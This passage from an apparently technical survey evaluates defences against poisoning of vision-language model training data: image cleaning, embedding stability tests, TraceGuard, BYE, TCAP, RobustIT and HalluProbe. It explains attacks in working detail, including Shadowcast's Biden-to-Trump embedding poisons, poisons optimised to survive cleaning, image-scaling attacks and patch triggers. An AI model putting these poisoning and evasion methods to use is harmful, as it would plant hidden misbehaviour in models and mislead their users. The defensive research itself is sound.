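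Other detectors use a VLM's internal activity to find altered pictures that people submit to a trained model. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives one direction in the model's hidden states that helps separate altered pictures from ordinary ones. *PIP* (2024) asks the VLM an irrelevant yes-or-no question about each picture, then classifies the picture from the model's attention pattern, meaning how much weight the model gives each part of its input.

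These methods are particularly weak against Shadowcast, which tries to make the encoder's output for the poisoned picture of Biden the same as its output for a genuine photograph of Trump. If the match were perfect, everything the language model computed from the two pictures would be the same, and a detector that used only those computations could not tell them apart. Real poisons match imperfectly, so they may leave some trace, but a closer match leaves less.

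### Cleaning every picture

A developer can clean a dataset without knowing which pictures are poisoned. The developer changes every picture slightly and then trains on all of them, hoping to ruin the attacker's careful adjustments while leaving the visible content intact.

JPEG compression is the option that takes the least computation. It divides a picture into small blocks and stores the finest detail in each block less precisely. Xu and colleagues compressed every training picture before tuning LLaVA-1.5, and Shadowcast remained effective in three of their four tasks. Random resizing and cropping during training did not stop it in any of the four.

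An attacker can also prepare for cleaning. Xu and colleagues did this by applying a random transformation T to the picture at each step of the optimisation, which amounts to solving

minimise average over T of ‖F(T(x_p)) − F(x_o)‖₂,

with the same perturbation budget as before. The attacker is now looking for changes that still work after cropping, for example, and not just on the original file. Poisons made this way did better against cropping. Adding an approximation of JPEG to the optimisation raised success rates after compression in most cases.

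Diffusion models can clean more thoroughly. One such method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the picture:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n,

where x is the picture, n is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, producing a picture that resembles those it learned from. Suppose colour values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.98. A budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 0.063, while the typical size of the noise is √0.02, or about 0.14. The noise is more than twice as large as the attacker's biggest change. But the attacker's changes work together and the noise is random, so some of their combined effect can survive.

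*DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of cleaning on poisoned VLM training data. In its scenario, an attacker collects a person's private photographs and tunes a VLM to reveal who that person is. To stop the VLM from learning the face, the owner of the photographs alters their pixels in advance by up to 8/255. These changes are the poison, so the attacker, rather than the defender, tries to clean the data.

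The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 on identifying people in new photographs. A low number means the poison still worked.

| Training photographs | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.0% |
| Poisoned | 2.1% |
| Poisoned, then resized | 3.3% |
| Poisoned, then lightly blurred | 15.2% |
| Poisoned, then cropped | 18.9% |
| Poisoned, then compressed (JPEG quality 50) | 24.4% |
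| Poisoned, then cleaned with DiffPure (100 steps) | 28.2% |
| Poisoned, then cleaned with DiffPure (250 steps) | 22.3% |
| Poisoned, then heavily blurred | 32.4% |

No method recovered more than about a third of the lost accuracy. Even the figure for heavy blurring is probably too high, because the model then tended to repeat what it had memorised regardless of the picture. Miao and colleagues had designed their poison to withstand blurring, noise, resizing and cropping, but not JPEG or DiffPure.

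Surviving poison may not explain all of the low numbers. Running DiffPure for longer made the results worse, and Miao and colleagues suggest that DiffPure was also distorting the faces. Training on unpoisoned photographs cleaned the same way would separate the two effects.

Shadowcast might be easier to disrupt than Miao and colleagues' poison. They only need to push a photograph's embedding away from where it belongs, and they poison most or all of a person's photographs. When they poisoned 80% of them, the model still identified people in 51% of tests. A Shadowcast attacker has to bring the embedding close to that of one particular face, and poisons only about 1% of the dataset. Cleaning the images might therefore stop Shadowcast without removing the whole perturbation, although JPEG compression evidently doesn't stop it reliably.

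General-purpose image models may clean better than DiffPure. Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to models such as FLUX and GPT-4o with a simple instruction like "Denoise the image". This removed or weakened six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes, and more capable image models generally did this better. In a test with 17 pictures, they ran an image model while optimising the protection, so that the protection could be adapted to the cleaning. The cleaning still worked on 83% of the pictures.

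Pleimling and colleagues did not test poisons aimed at VLMs, and their success measures suit someone who wants to misuse a picture, whereas a developer of training data has stricter needs. In one of their examples, a picture of a white tiger wearing a crown came back in high quality but with a slightly different tiger. A caption about a tiger may still be accurate after such a change, but a small change to a face could make a caption that names Joe Biden false. They warn that stronger settings remove more of the protection but can alter a person's facial identity. Charts and scanned documents would probably suffer too, since changing one digit can make the paired answer wrong.

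*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) measured this kind of loss in a system that answers questions by looking up pictures and text in a database. The attack plants altered pictures with matching text in the database, so it involves no training. Cleaning all 335,135 pictures with a diffusion-based method cut the attack's success rate by about 65 percentage points, but it also lowered the system's accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%. *CoDefend* (2025), which proposes a different cleaning method, also criticises the image quality of an earlier VLM defence based on DiffPure.

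The computing time is more manageable. The cleaning in *Poisoned-MRAG* took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics cards, or roughly one second per picture on one card. At that speed, 24 million pictures would take about 6,600 card-hours. A large developer could do this, but would be less willing to damage millions of clean pictures to neutralise a few dozen poisons that might not be there.

### Testing whether an embedding is stable

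A developer can avoid that damage by using the cleaned picture only for a test and keeping the original for training. The test embeds both versions and compares them:

s(x) = cos(F(x), F(T(x))),

where T is a mild transformation such as JPEG compression. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Mild compression should hardly affect the embedding of an ordinary photograph, but it might disrupt a poison and let the embedding move back toward what the picture shows. The filter flags pictures that score below a threshold.

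With invented numbers, a clean photograph of Biden might score 0.96 and a Shadowcast poison 0.74, so a threshold of 0.85 would separate them. But a poison designed to survive JPEG compression might score 0.93 and pass, while a clean scan of small print might score 0.81 because compression blurs the letters. A poison whose embedding survives the transformation therefore gets past both cleaning and stability tests. A stability test can still catch a poison that only partly survives, because its embedding can move noticeably yet stay close enough to Trump's for the attack to work.

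The choice of transformation also matters. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gradually adds noise to a picture and uses the similarity of its embeddings to decide when to stop and remove the noise. The method is meant to clean pictures that users give to a finished VLM, but a developer could perhaps also use the amount of noise a picture needs as a suspicion score.

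Miao and colleagues' embedding plots, which use VLM training data, offer some support for the idea. The poisoned photographs formed a group away from the clean ones. JPEG compression narrowed the gap, and DiffPure made the groups overlap more. A stability test would measure that kind of movement, but the plots don't show what its recall or false-positive rate would be.

Another version of the test runs the same picture through a different encoder. A poison optimised for encoder A may have little effect on encoder B. The two encoders' vectors aren't directly comparable, so the test has to compare relations between pictures, such as whether each encoder places the picture closer to reference photographs of Biden or of Trump.

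In the invented example below, each encoder's score for a picture is its cosine similarity to Biden minus its cosine similarity to Trump. The last column is the difference between the two encoders' scores, and the filter flags any picture with a difference above 0.20.

| Picture | Encoder A | Encoder B | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean portrait of Biden | 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27 | 0.77 − 0.52 = 0.25 | 0.02 |
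| Poison that affects only A | 0.58 − 0.80 = −0.22 | 0.76 − 0.53 = 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Poison that also affects B | 0.58 − 0.80 = −0.22 | 0.63 − 0.69 = −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Clean photograph, Biden small in a crowd | 0.48 − 0.41 = 0.07 | 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15 | 0.22 |

The filter catches the first poison, misses the second and wrongly flags the crowd scene. It also has an unrealistic advantage, because a developer wouldn't know to compare Biden with Trump. A real filter would need reference pictures for many concepts, and every extra comparison is another chance for the encoders to give conflicting results on a clean picture.

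The second poison is a realistic problem because Shadowcast poisons made with one encoder generally still work on another, though less well. Some detectable disagreement may often remain, but if an alteration misleads two encoders in the same way, they give the same wrong answer. An attacker who expected the test could also optimise a poison against several encoders at once. Truly unrelated encoders are also hard to find because, as Miao and colleagues note, many VLMs rely on CLIP-like representations of images.

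*MirrorCheck* (2024) also uses several encoders. A VLM describes the picture, a text-to-image model draws a new one from the description, and the encoders compare the two pictures. If the original was altered, the description should be wrong and the new picture shouldn't resemble it. The similarity scores are averaged in case the attacker used one of the encoders. If that encoder gave a similarity of 0.85 and three others gave 0.50, the average would still be only about 0.59.

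This could fail on Trump-to-Biden poisons even with reliable encoders. If the VLM describes "a man in a suit at a podium" without naming him, the drawing may resemble the original closely enough to pass. *MirrorCheck* is also a defence for finished models, so its results don't show how many training poisons a comparison between encoders would catch. For VLM poisons, the evidence on encoder disagreement is indirect and comes mainly from Xu and colleagues' transfer experiments.

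### Viewing the picture at the size used for training

A picture can also change after a person inspects it, because training software usually resizes it before the model trains on it. Image-scaling attacks exploit this step. Suppose a picture is 1,344 by 1,344 pixels and the encoder takes 336 by 336. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink the picture, keeps one pixel from each 4-by-4 block and discards the other 15.

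An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can replace them with pixels from a photograph of Trump. The encoder then receives a picture of Trump, but a person who opens the file sees Biden, perhaps with some faint speckling, because about 94% of the large picture is still an untouched photograph of Biden. The attacker can change the chosen pixels by any amount, so the attack isn't limited to a small perturbation budget.

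The attack depends heavily on how the software shrinks the image. If the software averages all 16 pixels in a block, changing one of them by the maximum of 255 moves the average by only about 16, so the hidden picture would be faint at most. Some other common methods combine four of the 16 pixels, so the attacker would have to control a quarter of the picture, and changes to that many pixels are much harder to hide. Random cropping can also spoil the attack by changing which pixels the software keeps.

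To check for this, a developer runs the training software's resizing code on every file and gives the resized images to the reviewers and filters. The poison is then an ordinary dirty-label example, a photograph of Trump with Biden's name, which a person would notice and a CLIP score might catch. The resizing code has to be exactly the same as in the training run. If the filter averages pixels and the training software keeps one in 16, the filter will pass a picture of Biden and the model will train on a picture of Trump.

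A developer can automate the search by shrinking each picture with both methods and flagging large differences, although fine patterns such as fences or woven cloth will cause some false alarms. None of this helps against Shadowcast, whose changes are just as faint at the encoder's input size, so a person who looked at the shrunken poison image would still see Joe Biden.

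## Comparing examples across the dataset and testing a trial model

A single Shadowcast poison has almost no effect. The attack works only when dozens of them change the model in the same direction. A developer can look for signs of that shared effect in the dataset before training, or train a trial model on the suspect data and examine it.

### Why successful poisons resemble one another

Li and colleagues built TraceGuard on this requirement. Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, such as calling Donald Trump "Joe Biden". For the attack to succeed, the poisons must raise J by at least some amount κ. To a first approximation, the increase is

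ΔJ = R + ε · Σ_z I(z),

where ε is the poisons' share of the dataset and z is a pattern that several poisons have in common. I(z) is the combined push from the poisons with that pattern, and R is everything the approximation leaves out. With 50 poisons among 3,550 pairs, all sharing one pattern, and a negligible R, I(z) must be at least 71 times κ, because the many clean examples dilute it.

A push that large is possible only if the poisons' gradients don't cancel. For n poisons with gradients g₁ to gₙ, the length of the average gradient ḡ is given by

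‖ḡ‖² = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩.

The average of 50 gradients of length 1 also has length 1 if they all point the same way, but only 1/√50, or about 0.14, if they are at right angles to one another. An attacker who makes the poisons less alike also makes their gradients less aligned, which tends to weaken the attack.

This argument applies to the model being trained, but a developer filtering the data doesn't have that model's gradients. TraceGuard instead uses embeddings from a public CLIP model, ViT-B/32, whose weights stay fixed. The argument doesn't guarantee that the poisons' resemblance will be visible in those embeddings, so that has to be tested.

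### Neighbours by image and neighbours by text

For each example, TraceGuard finds the ten others with the most similar pictures and the ten with the most similar texts. In a clean dataset the two groups should share many examples, because a photograph of Biden resembles other photographs of Biden and its caption resembles their captions.

Neighbor Support measures whether an example's neighbours by image also have similar texts:

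S(i) = (1/k) · Σⱼ ⟨e(tᵢ), e(tⱼ)⟩.

Here tᵢ is the text of example i, e(tᵢ) is its embedding, scaled to length 1, and the sum is over the k nearest neighbours by image. A second version finds the nearest neighbours by text and compares their images. A low value is suspicious in both versions.

Suppose a poison has the caption "Joe Biden speaks at a podium", but its picture's nearest neighbors are photographs of Trump. With k = 3, its caption might have similarities of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.60 to the captions of those photographs, giving a Neighbor Support of 0.60. A clean picture of Biden with the same caption would have other pictures of Biden as its nearest neighbors and might score 0.83.

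Neighbor Disagreement goes a step further by following neighbours of neighbours. Let P_img be a table whose row i gives the probability of stepping from example i to each of its neighbours by image, and let P_txt do the same for text. The score is

D(i) = ‖(P_img·P_txt)ᵢ − (P_txt·P_img)ᵢ‖₂,

where the subscript picks out row i. The first product shows where someone would land after a step by image and then a step by text, and the second product shows the result of taking the steps in the opposite order.

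In a small example with two neighbours per step, T1 to T3 are clean Trump pairs and B1 to B3 are clean Biden pairs. Within each trio, every pair's neighbours are the other two. The poison's neighbours are T1 and T2 by image, but B1 and B2 by text. A clean Biden pair has B1 and B2 as its neighbours by both image and text.

| Order of steps | From the poison | From the clean Biden pair |
|---|---|---|
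| Image, then text | T1 ¼, T2 ¼, T3 ½ | B1 ¼, B2 ¼, B3 ½ |
| Text, then image | B1 ¼, B2 ¼, B3 ½ | B1 ¼, B2 ¼, B3 ½ |

The poison's two rows don't overlap, and D is √0.75 (about 0.87), compared with 0 for the clean pair. Real clean pairs score above 0 because their neighbourhoods never match exactly.

Two more measures combine image and text. Image-Text Support Gap is high when an example is much closer to its neighbours in image than in text, or the reverse. Text-Span Erasure Gain deletes a phrase from the caption and checks whether the remaining text better fits the examples with the most similar images. Deleting "Joe Biden" from the poison's caption leaves "speaks at a podium", which suits a photograph of Trump just as well. The last of TraceGuard's six measures, phrase frequency, found almost no poisons from Shadowcast or MP-Nav when used alone.

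The table shows how many poisons Li and colleagues found with each of the other measures at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Measure | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor Disagreement | 90% | 75% |
| Text-Span Erasure Gain | 72% | 55% |
| Image-Text Support Gap | 70% | 0% |
| Neighbor Support, from image to text | 17% | 35% |
| Neighbor Support, from text to image | 6% | 80% |

Neighbor Disagreement alone found far more Shadowcast poisons than any of the filters tested on the same data. The poisons' scores also moved further from the clean examples' scores as the attack became stronger, although the number of poisons stayed the same. This fits the idea that the trace comes from whatever makes the attack work.

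The low figures for Neighbor Support on Shadowcast don't fit the simple account, in which a poison has a Biden caption and its nearest neighbours are photographs of Trump. One likely reason is that the dataset may not contain any photographs of Trump. A poison's nearest neighbours by image may then be other poisons, whose captions also name Biden.

### From six measures to a decision

TraceGuard has to decide which measures to trust and how much to remove without knowing the attack or the number of poisons. It does this in four steps:

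1. It converts each measure to a rank and combines the ranks into five lists, with the most suspicious examples at the top. Each example gets a count from 0 to 5, the number of lists that place it in their top tenth.
2. It picks the list whose top examples have the highest counts and chooses where to cut it. The possible cuts range from the top 1% to the top 70%.
3. It looks for a better set. Examples might share a phrase that is common among the suspicious ones and rare elsewhere, or a measure might drop sharply after a small group at the top.
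4. It removes the alternative set that stands out most by its counts, or the original set if no alternative qualifies.

In step 2, TraceGuard decides how many examples to remove by maximising p·(c − 2), where p is the share removed and c is the average count among the removed examples minus the average among the rest. If c is 3.5 for the top 5% and 2.6 for the top 10%, the scores are 0.075 and 0.06, so TraceGuard removes the top 5%. A larger set scores higher only if its average count is still well above that of the remaining examples.

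The third step was needed to find most of the MP-Nav poisons. The first selection contained 5% of the poisons (one of about 20) and 20.1% of the clean pairs, while the final one contained every poison and only 4.4% of the clean pairs.

### What TraceGuard removed

The full method removed 100% of the Shadowcast poisons and 7.39% of the clean pairs. A model trained on the remaining pairs gave the attacker's answer in 0.17% of tests, down from 97.17%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen clean pairs instead gave a rate of 98.17%, so shrinking the dataset doesn't explain the drop.

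TraceGuard also detected 90% of the poisons from CBV, which leaves captions unchanged, with a false-positive rate of 5.79%. But those poisons hardly worked even without a filter, so this is weak evidence.

Most of the examples TraceGuard removes are clean. With 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisons, a 7.39% false-positive rate means losing about 259 clean pairs. If recall stays at 100%, the precision, the share of removed examples that are poisons, is

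50 / (50 + 259) ≈ 16%.

It was 28% in Li and colleagues' own test, with about 100 poisons, and 12% for MP-Nav, with about 20. A person could look through 309 flagged pairs in an afternoon but would have trouble picking out the poisons. The practical choice is to delete all the flagged pairs, which is acceptable if they are not the dataset's only examples of something important.

The filtered Shadowcast model scored 18.83 points lower on the test of ordinary performance, but the false positives can't account for most of that loss. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues removed every poison and kept every clean pair, and performance still fell from 90.17% to 69.50%. Perhaps the model also learns something from the poisons, whose captions are true, that raises its score on this test.

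### How the captions help

Captions alone could not separate these poisons from clean data, but they helped when a filter compared them with the images. Text-Span Erasure Gain found most of the Shadowcast poisons by checking each phrase against the captions of similar images, while phrase frequency, which uses the same captions, did not.

A training experiment on MP-Nav seems to show an even larger effect. With the full method, the attack succeeded in 0.67% of tests. Without the two phrase-based measures, it succeeded in 90.33%, almost as often as with no filter (94.33%). It succeeded about as often without Neighbor Support (95.00%) or without the two measures of mismatch between neighbourhoods (93.33%).

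That comparison probably exaggerates how much the phrases matter. Li and colleagues say the versions with fewer measures stop at the first selection, which caught only one MP-Nav poison in 20 even with all six measures. Some of the increase from 0.67% to 90.33% would then come from the refinement step that those versions lack. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Where TraceGuard fails

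TraceGuard always removes some examples, even from a dataset with no poisons. In tests on clean datasets from a single source, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples. When Li and colleagues mixed several sources in equal amounts, it removed 20% overall, including 41% of the examples from CC3M (captioned web pictures) but only 6% of those from COCO's validation set (everyday photographs).

This matters for tuning sets like *FineVision*, which combines more than 200 sources. Caption styles differ between sources, so similar pictures can have quite different texts without any attack. Filtering out even 5% of the set's 24 million examples would remove 1.2 million, and removing that many would not show that anyone had poisoned the data.

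The choice of encoder is a more serious problem for detecting Shadowcast. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other encoders, keeping every other setting the same. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Encoder | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (the default) | 100% / 7.39% | 100% / 4.45% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2% / 5.09% | 0% / 5.03% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% / 11.28% | 0% / 11.28% |
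| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 49.90% | 100% / 53.30% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% / 7.39% | 0% / 9.65% |

OpenCLIP found every poison but also removed about half of the clean data. Only the default encoder did well on both attacks. A developer has no labels to check which encoder is working, and could not tell from the output, because the encoders that failed still removed hundreds of examples. Running all five and removing every example that any of them flagged would catch the poisons in this test, but would also remove at least half of the clean pairs.

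*DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one, by altering only the images. Three filters that used embeddings from two CLIP encoders did poorly at separating the poisoned images from clean ones, which is another reason for caution about fixed encoders.

TraceGuard may also miss small groups of poisons. Li and colleagues varied the share of poisons for four other attacks, including BadCLIP++. TraceGuard found no BadCLIP++ poisons at any of the four tested shares between zero and 5%, although it removed 10% of each dataset. Li and colleagues did not run this test on Shadowcast, so perfect recall on about 100 poisons doesn't guarantee the same on 50. When they put four attacks in one dataset, TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poisons from three and almost none from the fourth, probably because it selects only one suspicious set.

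TraceGuard had mixed results against attackers who knew how it works. In several cases, changes that hid the poisons also disabled them. When Li and colleagues altered MP-Nav's images to evade the filter, its recall fell to 75%, but the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 94% to about 4%. Text-Guided Backdoor, however, evaded detection and kept working. The tests did not include a version of Shadowcast designed to evade TraceGuard.

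Computing time is a smaller obstacle. On a dataset of about 590,000 examples, computing the embeddings and first scores took 79 to 107 minutes, and the later steps took about two hours. Total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples, or more slowly.

### Examining attention in a trial model

A developer can also train a trial model on the suspect data and look for signs of poisoning inside it. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding such checks because their text attack survived 11 defences that worked on the data alone, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

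BYE, short for Believe Your Eyes, uses the trial model's attention pattern. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*. They noticed that a small patch used as a trigger draws most of a poisoned model's attention, at the expense of the objects in the picture. BYE therefore measures how widely the attention is spread when the model begins its answer:

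H = −Σₜ aₜ · log aₜ,

where aₜ is the share of attention on part t of the image. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 parts. If its attention is spread evenly over all of them, H is log 576, or about 6.4 with natural logarithms. If it is concentrated on four parts, H is about 1.4.

BYE calculates H for every training example in every layer and keeps the layers where the values form two clearly separate groups. It averages H over those layers, deletes the group with low values and retrains the model on the rest.

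Rong and colleagues tested BYE on two VLMs and four datasets. They put a small black square in the middle of 10% of the training pictures and changed the answers for those pictures to "Backdoor Attack!". BYE caught between 80% and 99.8% of the poisons, and at least 92% of the examples it removed were poisons. For LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the attack's success rate fell from 97.32% to 0.05%. Judging by the precision and recall in that test, BYE wrongly removed about seven of 5,600 clean examples.

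But concentrated attention is a sign of only one kind of trigger, and only on certain models. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) also tested triggers spread over the whole picture, such as a second image blended faintly into the first. On the VLM InternVL2.5, BYE caught 96% of the poisons that used a patch and none that used a blended image. On LLaVA-NeXT, a newer relative of LLaVA, it missed most of the patches as well. In two tests with the blended trigger, BYE kept the poisons and deleted clean examples, and the retrained model got every ordinary question wrong.

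TCAP measures how attention is divided between the developer's standing instructions, the image and the user's question. For each attention head (one of many units in a layer that assign attention separately), it adds up the shares:

α = (α_instructions, α_image, α_question).

In a model trained on triggered examples, a few attention heads in the later layers behave abnormally when the trigger is present. Some attend much more to the image and less to the instructions, and others do the reverse.

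TCAP searches the last eight layers for the ten heads whose attention to the instructions best separates a small group of examples from the rest. Each head then votes on every example. A statistical method weights the votes by each head's estimated reliability, and TCAP removes the examples that are more likely than not to be poisons.

On ScienceQA, with three VLMs and five kinds of trigger, TCAP caught between 70% and 100% of the poisons, and at least 87% of the examples it removed were poisons. With Qwen3-VL and a patch as the trigger, 97% of the examples TCAP removed were poisons, compared with 15% for BYE. TCAP also worked when the trigger was in the question, such as an added "Hello!".

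All of these tests used poisoned examples with a trigger and changed answers. Neither paper reports a test on poisons with truthful text and no trigger, and Li and colleagues did not include BYE or TCAP among the ten defences they compared with TraceGuard. How well BYE and TCAP would work against Shadowcast is unknown.

Results on Shadowcast would probably be poor. Its poisons have no patch to draw attention, and the trial model could process one like any other portrait and still produce the wrong name. Poisons also made up 10% of the data in most of the tests, and never less than 5% in TCAP's, whereas Shadowcast needs only about 1%. Such a small group might not form a separate cluster even if the model's attention to it differed slightly.

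### Training so that poisons have less effect

Robust tuning changes the training but leaves the poisons in the dataset. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called RobustIT, which trains only the connector and some of the layers that handle words, and adds two restraints.

The first relies on the fact that small changes to an input often break a trigger but rarely change what a picture shows. RobustIT makes an altered copy of each example by shifting the picture's colours or flipping it, and by dropping or replacing words in the instruction. Training then adds the penalty

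‖H(x) − H(A(x))‖² + ‖E(t) − E(A(t))‖²,

where H is the connector, E is the part that embeds words, and A makes the altered copy of the picture x or the text t. The penalty discourages the model from relying on details that don't survive the changes. The second restraint suppresses channels in the connector that respond unusually strongly, because triggers tend to produce such responses.

Xun and colleagues report that RobustIT brought the success rates of seven backdoor attacks close to zero and added less than 15% to training cost. Li and colleagues then tried it on the two attacks without a trigger. On one of these, MP-Nav, it lowered the success rate by 94.33 points, slightly more than TraceGuard's 93.67, but ordinary performance fell by 36.83 points, compared with 14.17 for TraceGuard. Removing all the poisons and nothing else lowered performance on this test by about 18 points, about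 half of RobustIT's loss.

The comparison came out differently on Shadowcast, where RobustIT cut the success rate by 89.50 points and TraceGuard by 97.00, but RobustIT lost less ordinary performance, 13.67 points against 18.83. Robust tuning can evidently weaken these attacks without finding any poisons. It may do so by making the model learn less from all of its training data, which would explain the loss on MP-Nav, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

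Another version of robust tuning depends more directly on a trigger. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers or replaces a small part of each picture and compares the model's output before and after. A backdoored model tends to keep giving the attacker's fixed answer, so training penalises outputs that stay too similar. This signal is unlikely to single out Shadowcast, because covering the corner of a portrait shouldn't change the name a model gives, whether that name is right or wrong.

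### Probing a trial model with ordinary images

A trial model can also reveal an attack through its answers. The group behind CBV developed a probe that needs neither the training data nor the trigger. As Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *HalluProbe*, poisoned examples repeat the attacker's word so often that the model becomes more inclined to use it everywhere. A clear picture normally hides this tendency, so HalluProbe adds noise to the picture and exaggerates the effect of the noise on each possible next word y:

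score(y) = (1 + λ) · ℓ(y | noisy picture) − λ · ℓ(y | clear picture).

Here ℓ is the model's raw score for the word and λ sets the strength of the exaggeration. The result favours words the model would add without visual evidence. HalluProbe also generates a description with a method that suppresses such words and keeps only the words missing from that description.

HalluProbe repeats this for 100 ordinary photographs and counts the remaining words. If "dog" makes up 12% of them and the next most common word 5%, the gap of seven percentage points suggests a backdoor. In a clean model, the two most common words might be half a point apart. In tests with six attacks and three VLMs, HalluProbe distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with over 90% accuracy. The developer has to set the threshold for the gap using a model known to be backdoored.

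HalluProbe gives one result for the whole model, though the most common word could help a developer find the poisons that taught the model that word. Guo and colleagues designed it mainly for attacks that change labels, and they discuss clean-label attacks separately. A few dozen captions mentioning Biden might not make his name stand out, because words such as "man" or "table" can be far more common in image descriptions.

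Shadowcast has a different weakness because it acts on ordinary pictures. The tester doesn't have to guess a trigger, as with a backdoored model, and can just show the model a photograph of Trump. If the attack succeeds 95% of the time, a single photograph will usually reveal it. A developer who doesn't suspect Trump in particular could test the model on a few photographs each of 1,000 well-known people, objects and warning lights. That would produce only a few thousand answers, and a program could check most of them against the correct names.

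Such a test can detect only attacks on the concepts it includes, and an attacker could choose an obscure one. Persuasion attacks are harder to detect because the answers can't be checked against a single correct name, and even a clean model often praises video games. A developer would have to compare many answers with those of a model tuned on trusted data.

If the probe finds that the model calls Trump "Biden", searching the training data becomes much easier, because the developer knows which two people to compare. The developer can embed every picture whose caption names Biden, using the encoder from training, and check whether it is closer to photographs of Trump than to photographs of Biden.
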